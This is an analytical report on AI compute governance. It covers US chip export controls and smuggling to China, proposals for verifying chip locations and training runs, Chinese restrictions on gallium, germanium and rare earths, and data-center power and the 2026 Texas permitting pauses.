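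Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites an earlier Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The quarter's sales cannot include most of the chips in Hong Kong, since $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is only $4,000 a chip, too little for an H200. So by autumn Chinese import policy was limiting the supply of these chips to China more than American licensing was.

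Congress wants to take some of the decision away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A version of the bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, over the objections of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). That version would require exporters to get a licence for chips above one performance level, ban sales to countries of concern above a higher level, and let Congress block individual licences. Eastland reports that in early December congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defense act, together with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, but neither was yet law.

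### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS report by Grunewald and Fist, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's if one developer could gather all the chips in one place, but it is under 1% of the AI chips that designers have shipped worldwide.

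Court cases give a minimum for the scale of smuggling, and the alleged quantities have grown. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people over "hundreds" of Nvidia chips (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). In March 2026 they charged three others with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the government counted 17 defendants in six investigations (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). Assuming a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, each billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips.

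The best-known investigation, into the Singapore company Megaspeed, has not led to charges. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. At the same assumed price, that is 115,000 chips. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to sell to the company, which they will probably not get. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies that a subsidiary on the same list diverted any chips, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

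Chinese developers can rent access to chips that they are not allowed to import. Bresnick (2026) reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on advanced American chips in third countries. For most of the period since 2022, export rules focused more on where a chip went than on who used it remotely. BIS now maintains that its rules already covered a data center whose main remote customer was Chinese, but some companies had not read them that way.

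A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 explicitly covers remote access. Exporters anywhere in the world need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. At the rate per chip used earlier, 750 H100s would take about four months to do a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's and more than 50 years to do one the size of Grok 4's. The limit is low enough to rule out frontier training at any single site. It also applies to the total across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between buildings.

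Under the rule, an exporter must find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the Chinese use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless they are for American companies that file reports. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027, and officials will decide case by case, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

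It is too early to know how well the rule works, but the money involved suggests that rented chips had become a bigger channel than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Some of that loss would come from wider licensing in Southeast Asia rather than from Chinese tenants, but the total is many times the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in its best recent quarter. Enforcement will also depend on the countries that host the data centers. Malaysia has said it will require data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use.

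### Refusing or selling

Supporters of denial argue that China's AI industry lacks chips more than anything else, so each one sold helps it catch up. Bresnick calls chip shortages the most serious threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, has said that his company's problem is bans on chip shipments, not money. Supporters also point to the Chinese military, which has tried to buy American chips and uses models that Chinese companies trained on them. Bresnick concedes that several military uses, such as recognizing objects in images, don't necessarily need advanced chips.

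There is strong evidence that denial limits the quantity of compute China gets. The 879,000 approved chips would have provided at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. Delivering all of them would have roughly doubled China's new supply for the year, leaving aside smuggling and smaller Chinese chipmakers. The 3.4 million chips that companies requested would have been nearly four times Huawei's expected output.

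It is less clear that a lead in chips produces an equal lead in models. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. On that trend alone, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would trail by

8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

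The compute the two companies used for these models may not have differed tenfold, and R1 may have learned from o1's outputs. But if followers can copy that quickly, a large national advantage in chips may give the leading developers a lead of only a few months. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for its best developer, rather than as many as the United States has, and that it can probably already build a cluster of 100,000 chips. CSIS expects the controls to matter more by 2030, when a single frontier model may require millions of chips.

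Supporters of selling chips to China argue that sales will keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips and slow Huawei's growth by making it compete. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials reportedly came to think that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence while newer chips stayed out of reach. Kessler defended the policy by saying it would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

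Chinese companies seem to want to depend on Nvidia. They applied for millions of chips, and they prefer its CUDA software to Chinese alternatives. But the Chinese government doesn't want them to. It has told data center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and it held up imports of the H200. The United States therefore cannot create the dependence without Beijing's consent. Supporters of sales could reply that Beijing would hardly bother to resist if dependence were not a real risk, and they may be right.

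The claim that selling AI chips to China holds back Huawei is weak in the short term. Memory limits the number of advanced chips Huawei can make, and Chinese demand for AI computing exceeds the supply, so an imported H200 in 2026 would mostly have added to China's compute instead of replacing a Huawei Ascend. The argument is stronger over a longer period. If Chinese engineers kept writing for CUDA, Huawei would find it harder to develop software for its own chips, and lower expected sales might discourage investment. Chinese state subsidies reduce the second effect, because they will probably continue whatever Washington does.

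Sales to China also help fund American research, and China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue. But Nvidia reported 73% revenue growth in early 2026 with no data center revenue from China, and it expects the November rule to have no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for chips. During a shortage, selling to China leaves fewer chips for American buyers. For this reason, the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have given American buyers first refusal. Nvidia lobbied against the bill, and Congress dropped it. If supply catches up with demand, the financial case for selling to China will improve.

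Overall, the evidence favours denying China chips for now, at least if the aim is to limit how much compute it has in the next few years. The idea that sales would slow Huawei has hardly been tested, because China received so few H200s. A fair test would require several years of open sales to see whether Chinese developers moved work away from Ascend chips. The United States could not easily undo the effects, because chips already sold would keep working after the policy changed.

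### Counting chips after the sale

An export licence covers a transaction, but a chip lasts for years and can change hands. Several proposals would let an authority track chips afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors. Only two include customer checks by companies that rent out compute, the measure closest to existing American law.

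| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customer checks at foreign data centers | In force in American law since 19 November, with public comments open until 18 January 2027 |
| Disclosure of remote users in H200 licence applications | In force since January 2026 |
| Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | In the Chip Security Act, which leaders have cleared for the defense act |
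| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | A company requirement for smaller cloud providers outside the United States |
| International registry from factory to data center | Proposal |
| International inspection of data centers | Proposal |

A registry would track each chip from manufacture to disposal, including every sale and move. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining a registry with customer checks, production limits and hardware that cannot exceed a set amount of computation. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs, but acknowledge that the political will and some of the technology do not yet exist. The concentrated supply chain makes a registry more practical than the rest of the plan, though someone would still have to verify the chips' reported locations.

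Location checks could do this remotely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that prove where they are by replying to servers in known places. A server sends a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

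200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

away. A server in Singapore that gets such a reply can rule out mainland China, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. The method reveals only a rough location, which should make it easier for companies to accept. But anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and Scher and Thiergart think chips will probably need better protection against tampering. A chip that stops replying would also alert the authority without showing where it went.

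The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The text that congressional leaders cleared in December 2026 seems to allow inventory monitoring as an alternative. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that its software can track processors for American government audits. This weakens the objection, although software that helps honest customers pass audits may not stop dishonest customers.

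Inspectors could start with much simpler tools. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The operator could account for its chip-hours to show that too few remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Suppose an agreement banned runs above 10^25 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a chip does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a run of that size would take about 7 million chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 chips has nearly 88 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator would have to account for about 92% of them to rule out a violation. Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work, but only on computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and no such facility exists yet.

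These measures all work best on chips that an authority already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's AI chips to an owner but only 15% to a specific building. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with legal powers and informants would find more. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site of that size would need about four years for a training run as large as Grok 4's but only ten days for one as large as DeepSeek-V3's. Inspectors enforcing an agreement could therefore catch a single site doing one of today's largest training runs much more easily than one repeating a frontier run from 2024.

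## Refined minerals

Most of the chokepoints described so far are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all cooperate with American export controls to some degree. China, the main target of those controls, has its own chokepoint because it refines most of the gallium, germanium and rare earths used in chips, chipmaking machines and data centers. It has restricted exports of these materials since 2023.

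### What the minerals do

AI processors consist mostly of silicon, so gallium matters mainly in the parts around them. Manufacturers combine it with nitrogen or arsenic to make other semiconductors. Gallium nitride goes into chips that convert electrical power, and gallium arsenide into lasers, light detectors and radio chips.

Germanium in the glass core of optical fibre helps keep the light from escaping. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack. Makers of infrared lenses, which are mostly for military use, compete for the same metal.

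Neodymium, one of the 17 metals called rare earths, makes very strong magnets when combined with iron and boron, and a little dysprosium or terbium helps the magnets withstand heat. Chipmaking tools use these magnets in their motors, so a magnet shortage would delay new tools. Factories could keep running the tools they already have.

### Built, not found

Gallium has no dedicated mines, but refineries can recover it while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million of gallium. In *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), Schnebele (2026) estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of the metal. Primary production in 2025 was only about 900 tonnes, and China accounted for 99% of it. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between bauxite and aluminium, but recover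 almost none of the gallium, according to Akimitsu.

Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, after cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Schnebele estimates that these countries, South Korea and Ukraine still have about 100 tonnes a year of idle capacity, roughly five times what American manufacturers consume. But Chinese plants could produce about 700 tonnes a year more than they do now, enough to flood the market if a competitor reopened.

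Germanium comes mainly from zinc processing. Estimates of China's share of production range from about 60% to 79%, but Tolcin (2026) warns in another USGS summary, *Germanium*, that the available figures are hard to verify. For rare earths, Akimitsu puts China's share at 52% of reserves, 69% of mining and 90% of processing. Geology therefore explains part of China's position in rare earths, but very little of its position in gallium.

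### Why a tenfold price rise hardly matters

Akimitsu uses a simple rule for how a mineral's price affects the price of what it goes into:

rise in product's cost ≈ mineral's share of that cost × rise in mineral's price

Suppose that gallium makes up 0.01% of the cost of an AI chip and its share of a server, which together cost $40,000. The gallium costs $4. If its price rises tenfold, an increase of 900%, the same amount costs $40:

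0.01% × 900% = 0.09%, or $36

The share is hypothetical, but the conclusion holds for any share this small. A server maker would not cancel an order over $36, but it could not ship a server without the power chips. The danger to AI hardware is therefore the loss of supply.

For the same reason, chipmakers are protected in a partial shortage, because they can outbid almost everyone else. In June 2026 a supplier to Japan's electronics and semiconductor industry paid $2,925 a kilogram for gallium, the top of the Rotterdam price range, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Γάλλιο* (2026). China would have to cut off nearly all the gallium to stop chip production, because a higher price alone would not stop it.

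### Five measures and two suspensions

| Start | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for all exports of gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
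| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider controls, including on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China announced both December 2024 bans a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory. The October 2025 rules went further, because they would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for products made outside China. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) describes the threshold as 0.1% of a product's value. On that reading, a $150 million lithography machine would need a licence if it contained $150,000 of Chinese rare earths. The usual American threshold for sales to China is 25%. (Rhodium Group describes a narrower rule, covering magnets and products that contain Chinese dysprosium or terbium.)

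President Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. After he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October 2025, both governments backed down. China suspended the October rules on 7 November and the ban on sales to the United States two days later, each for about a year. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), the United States reportedly agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended export restrictions to foreign subsidiaries half owned by blacklisted companies.

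When the suspensions came up for renewal in November 2026, China extended them by only about two months. On 9 November it extended the pause on the October rules to 10 January, when the trade truce also expires (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States then issued its rule on remote access to AI chips days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). The ministry nevertheless extended the other suspension on 24 November.

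VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, as saying that the extended suspension was "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". Exporters still need a licence for every shipment, so Beijing can slow deliveries without reviving the ban.

### What happened to prices and supply

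Chinese export curbs have raised prices. Gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). By September 2026, gallium and germanium cost nine to ten times as much as in 2023, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026).

Besides China's controls, conflict in the Middle East contributed to the price rise by disrupting aluminium production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* (2026). But a general shortage should raise prices inside China as well. In August 2026 gallium cost $2,101 a kilogram in Rotterdam and only about $247 in China, according to Стандарт's *Един метал удари исторически рекорд, преобръща цялата електроника* (2026). If those prices are right, the controls probably explain most of the gap.

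The effect on American supply is harder to see. The USGS summaries give these quantities in tonnes:

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium consumption | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Gallium metal imports | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Germanium metal imports | 14 | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| Germanium dioxide imports | 15 | 14 | 11 | 17 |

*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) concludes from these figures that China failed to gain lasting leverage. That conclusion is well supported for gallium. American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025 and consumption rose slightly, although the ban was in force for most of the year. Japan, Germany and Canada sell purified gallium to the United States, and some American companies routed shipments through third countries, according to *China suspends ban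 on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (Evertiq, 2025).

American imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 110 in 2025. But China had supplied less than 5% of them before the controls, so lost Chinese wafers can explain very little of the drop. More seriously, the consumption figures exclude gallium inside finished components from Asia, which American data centers also need.

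The conclusion is much less secure for germanium. China's total exports of germanium metal fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. The USGS has not published an estimate of American consumption since 2021. Kumar and Kotasthane infer from stockpiling, recycling and lower exports that consumption held up, which is plausible but unproven. Makers of infrared optics did struggle, and one optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use in 18 months, partly by switching materials.

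Nobody seems to have documented these measures delaying a training run or reducing the output of AI chips or chipmaking tools, though Rhodium Group warns that a germanium shortage could stall data center construction. In November 2024 the USGS estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could cost the United States $3.4 billion in GDP. That is about 17 times what American buyers spent on imports of the two materials in 2025, including gallium arsenide wafers, but about 0.01% of the American economy.

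### What China gained from the threat

The delay of the Affiliates Rule is the clearest sign that the mineral controls affected American export policy, although tariffs were part of the same deal. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the controls also helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

China's threat to restrict minerals did not remove the existing American chip controls. Trump said after the truce that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would stay off limits to China, and a year later his government tightened the rules on rented chips. He allowed H200 sales a month after the truce, but the timing alone does not show that minerals were the reason. The threat seems to have discouraged new American restrictions more than it reversed old ones.

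The MATCH Act, the pending American bill on chipmaking equipment, would be another test. Rhodium Group expects that China could respond by restricting magnets, tungsten or molybdenum, all of which toolmakers need. American officials would then have to weigh the damage to Chinese factories against delays at their own suppliers, including ASML. If China does nothing, its later warnings will be less credible.

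### How long a replacement would take

A stockpile is the quickest protection, and for gallium it would be cheap. American manufacturers held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, about nine weeks' use. A two-year reserve of 38 tonnes would cost about $80 million at the Rotterdam price, roughly half the price of an EUV machine. The metal would be hard to find, because 38 tonnes is more than four years of primary production outside China. Chinese exporters also have to name an end user, which makes it hard to buy their gallium for storage.

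The American government has not always prepared for a germanium shortage. Its stockpile plan for the 2025 fiscal year allowed it to sell up to 5 tonnes of the metal and included no purchases.

Recycling helps more with germanium than with gallium. American companies recover germanium from factory scrap and old military optics, but they recover gallium only from factory scrap. Recyclers collect under 5% of discarded rare-earth magnets, and the main alternative, the ferrite magnet, is about a tenth as strong. Manufacturers can, however, use less of the scarcest elements. The US Department of Energy estimates that if the price doubled, they would cut the heavy rare earths in some magnets by about 43%.

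A refinery that already processes bauxite or zinc can supply gallium by adding recovery equipment, so new supply doesn't require a new mine. Metlen in Greece and Alcoa in Australia plan to produce about 150 tonnes a year by 2028, according to Стандарт. That is almost eight times current American consumption, but it would not end the world's dependence on China, since demand is also expected to grow. S&P Global expects growth of about 12% a year from 1,000 tonnes in 2025, which would add about 400 tonnes by 2028.

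The American government is paying $18.1 million toward a sevenfold expansion of germanium refining at a plant in Utah, to 20 tonnes a year (Project Blue's *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications*, 2026). American consumption was about 30 tonnes in 2021. The plant will still need a source of raw germanium. Rare earths will take longest. The International Energy Agency estimates that mining projects outside China take about eight years on average, and the ore then needs a processing plant.

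These projects are viable at today's prices but might not be if Beijing lifted its controls completely. Gallium could then again sell for a fraction of the current Rotterdam price, and the new plants might close as the German and Hungarian ones did. Akimitsu therefore recommends guaranteed purchases or a price floor. Without either, suspending the controls could protect China's position better than enforcing them.

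### Could China govern training this way?

China has a near-monopoly on gallium, clear legal authority over its refiners and a record of using that authority, but it has no way to identify or choose the end user. A licensing official in Beijing knows who buys a drum of gallium, but the metal may then pass through a purifier, a wafer maker, a chip company and a server maker before it reaches a data center, and each server contains only a tiny amount. To deprive one American developer, China would have to cut off companies that also supply phone makers, carmakers and quite possibly Chinese factories. Even then, the developer's existing chips would keep running.

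So these minerals could not be used to monitor frontier training or stop a particular run. They can serve as a counter-threat, which requires much less precision because China only has to convince Washington that a new chip restriction would do more harm than good.

How long the threat lasts depends on why China dominates each material. Kumar and Kotasthane distinguish between a lead based on low prices, which higher prices can erode, and one based on skills that others lack, as in advanced lithography. Several countries have produced gallium before and could do so again within a few years. China's position is stronger in heavy rare earths and magnets, and Rhodium Group expects it to last at least until the end of the decade. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chipmaking tools, so China could also be fairly selective and refuse magnets to a particular company.

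## Electricity and data center sites

Electricity has no chokepoint comparable to ASML or China's gallium refineries. Coal, gas, nuclear, wind and solar plants all generate it, every country has some of these plants, and local governments hold most of the authority over new sites.

### From chips to megawatts

An AI chip that draws about 1 kilowatt needs very roughly another 0.4 for networking, cooling and the rest of the site. For the example cluster of 100,000 chips:

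100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW, or 140 megawatts

This is close to Epoch AI's average of 128 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work but also draw more power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts.

The largest sites are now several times that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and Abilene 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 has nearly seven times the power of the example cluster, and the true ratio is higher because Epoch AI's figures leave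 out cooling. Epoch AI says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's 10% lead over Colossus 2 is too small to establish which site is bigger.

### Expensive power now or cheap power later

Developers care more about when they get power than about what it costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in the United States, worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner $441 million, while opening a year late would cost about $550 million. The model rests on public data and many debatable assumptions, but the conclusion is plausible because the chips cost far more than the electricity. A government that raised the price of power would probably deter few frontier developers.

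Getting a grid connection can take years, so many developers generate their own power. *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026) reports that new transmission projects in Texas take five to seven years. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports more than 350 announced campuses above 100 megawatts, and the largest proposals are for AI sites that would run entirely off the grid. According to Hester, the developer Pacifico Energy has a permit for 7.65 gigawatts of gas generation on one ranch in West Texas, enough for more than five million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.

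Developers that generate power on site also face a wait, since heavy-duty gas turbines ordered now may not arrive until the 2030s. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of them, so turbines are the most concentrated part of the power supply. But developers can also use smaller turbines, gas engines, batteries and solar panels. A turbine shortage is a bottleneck, and it would become a chokepoint only if the manufacturers' governments agreed to block sales to AI companies and the substitutes also ran short.

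### Short of power, or short of chips

The scarcest input differs by country. The times in the table are estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They cover both grid-connected and self-powered sites and exclude early planning. The entries in the last column are judgments.

| Country | Months from project approval to running chips | Main limit on new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | about 22, before any delay from the war in Iran | American export licences for chips |
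| United States | about 24 | Grid connections and local permits |
| United Kingdom | about 34 | Grid connections, which can take five years or more outside Scotland |
| Germany | about 42 | A congested grid |
| China | no comparable estimate | AI chips and their memory |

In an opinion piece for CEPA, an American think tank, Elly Rostoum argues that electricity increasingly limits how much computing capacity the United States can build, while chips limit China. The claim about the United States needs some qualification. Slow grid connections have delayed growth there but haven't stopped it, and the country still hosts around three quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute and builds faster than most countries.

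The Chinese half is easier to check with numbers. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts for its computing hardware and the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). For Colossus 2, Epoch AI (2026) projects 1,531 megawatts and the capacity of 1.82 million H100s when the site is complete. The power for each H100-equivalent is:

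Horinger: 170 MW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW

Colossus 2: 1,531 MW ÷ 1,824,000 ≈ 0.84 kW

Huawei's Horinger site needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same theoretical computing speed. To match the finished Colossus 2 with the same equipment, Huawei would need about 3.8 gigawatts, half of what Pacifico Energy has permission to build on its ranch. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists roughly 112,000 chips at Horinger, which implies that Huawei would also need 2.5 million chips to match Colossus 2. It will make only about 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types this year. China has enough electricity to run inefficient chips but cannot make enough of them.

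A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China may overtake the United States in compute after 2030, because it might have its own EUV machines by then while American developers face worse power shortages. This guess depends on lithography that China has not yet demonstrated. If it proves right, American chip controls will lose their effectiveness at about the time China's electricity supply becomes an advantage.

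Each country generates its own electricity, so neither government could use it to hold back the other's developers, short of sabotage. Control over electricity lets a government restrict only the data centers on its own territory.

### Texas stops approving connections

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs that grid, had requests for 474 gigawatts, while its highest demand ever was 91 gigawatts, according to POWER magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Many of the requests were speculative, and in September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totaling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study. The state had also asked 377 data center firms about their water and power use, but only 28 had answered,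 according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

ERCOT responded the same day by pausing the group study. It also stopped approving the final step, switching on the power, for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) explains that the pause mostly affected about 300 large projects. It did not apply to:

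- sites that generate their own power and need no grid connection
- projects of 25 to 75 megawatts, which had to fill in a survey but which ERCOT has no authority to stop
- projects below 25 megawatts, which did not even have to fill in the survey
- El Paso and parts of East Texas and the Panhandle, which are on other grids

Data centers already running could also keep operating. A limit of 75 megawatts may make sense for protecting a grid, but it is high if the concern is AI training. A site just under the limit could run about 54,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Those chips would finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine months at the rate per chip used earlier.

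The pause seems to have delayed the large projects very little, at least at first. ERCOT had never expected to finish its group study before April 2027, and by late August it had not changed that date. Utilities and power companies mostly welcomed the order because it might remove speculative projects from the queue. Companies that sell on-site generation were even more pleased, according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*. An executive at one of them, Atlas Energy Solutions, said that customers who once discussed contracts of five to seven years now wanted 15 to 20 because they no longer planned to use the grid. These suppliers have an interest in making demand look strong, and Atlas's customers had started this shift before August, but restricting grid connections does give developers an obvious reason to build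 without them.

Off-grid sites still need environmental permits. Hester pointed out in July that a private gas plant avoids ERCOT's rules but must comply with the federal Clean Air Act, so the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality had become one of the main regulators of where AI data centers go. On 21 September, Abbott told the commission to stop issuing all data center-related permits until ERCOT had finished its review. This formally closed the biggest gap in the August order within seven weeks, but in October environmental groups noticed that some construction permits were still being issued. The commission said it had suspended them, and it replaced its automated filing system with paper applications.

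The two pauses followed different schedules. Abbott lost his re-election bid to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter moratorium, on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and permits resumed by 16 November, as Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* report. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility regulators will discuss them a week later.

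Texas had more power over new sites than the August order suggested, since nearly every large site needs a grid connection or an air permit and the state controls both. But Governor Abbott acted because of electricity bills, water and neighbours' complaints. A state concerned about dangerous training could deny the same approvals, if its laws allowed it to do so for that purpose, but a developer could then build in another state or country. Denial would work only if many jurisdictions acted together, and it would not affect existing data centers.

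### Finding the large sites

Electricity is much more useful for detecting frontier training than for stopping it. Even Epoch AI, which has no legal powers, can find most very large sites. It starts from company announcements, news reports and social media, then checks satellite images, permits and sometimes thermal images taken from above. To estimate a site's power use, it multiplies the number of chips, if known, by the server power per chip. Otherwise it uses the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. For Colossus 2, it identified rows of coolers outside the buildings and also had reports of how much power the owner had requested from the Memphis utility.

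These estimates can change. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its figure for Horinger from 184 to 170 megawatts and its estimate of the site's computing capacity by 9%. Errors of this size matter little to an authority that only wants to know which sites could do a frontier run. Small sites are a bigger problem, because Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach about 100 megawatts. A developer could spread its chips over several smaller sites, but it would have to link them and hide each one.

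A government can require companies to disclose information that satellite images don't show. ERCOT's audit included more than 250 questions, including who owns and controls each project, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). By early December, 95% of the projects had replied, compared with 7% of companies in the earlier survey. The two groups were not the same, but the most likely reason for the difference is that companies in the audit could lose their grid connection if they didn't reply. That threat is strongest before a site opens. Texas regulators are now considering a standard contract for large users that would also let ERCOT and state officials check on them after their sites open.

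When KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) appeared on 3 December, companies had agreed to publish their answers for only six projects, partly because they did not want to reveal exact locations. Confidential answers would be enough for a regulator, but outside researchers could not check them.

Off-grid sites do not appear in a utility's records, but they still have gas pipelines, cooling equipment and usually air permits, so a large one would be difficult to hide. There could be little warning, however. Hester reports that Texas approved one 519-megawatt gas plant about three weeks after the application, and that some smaller plants can register without individual public notice.

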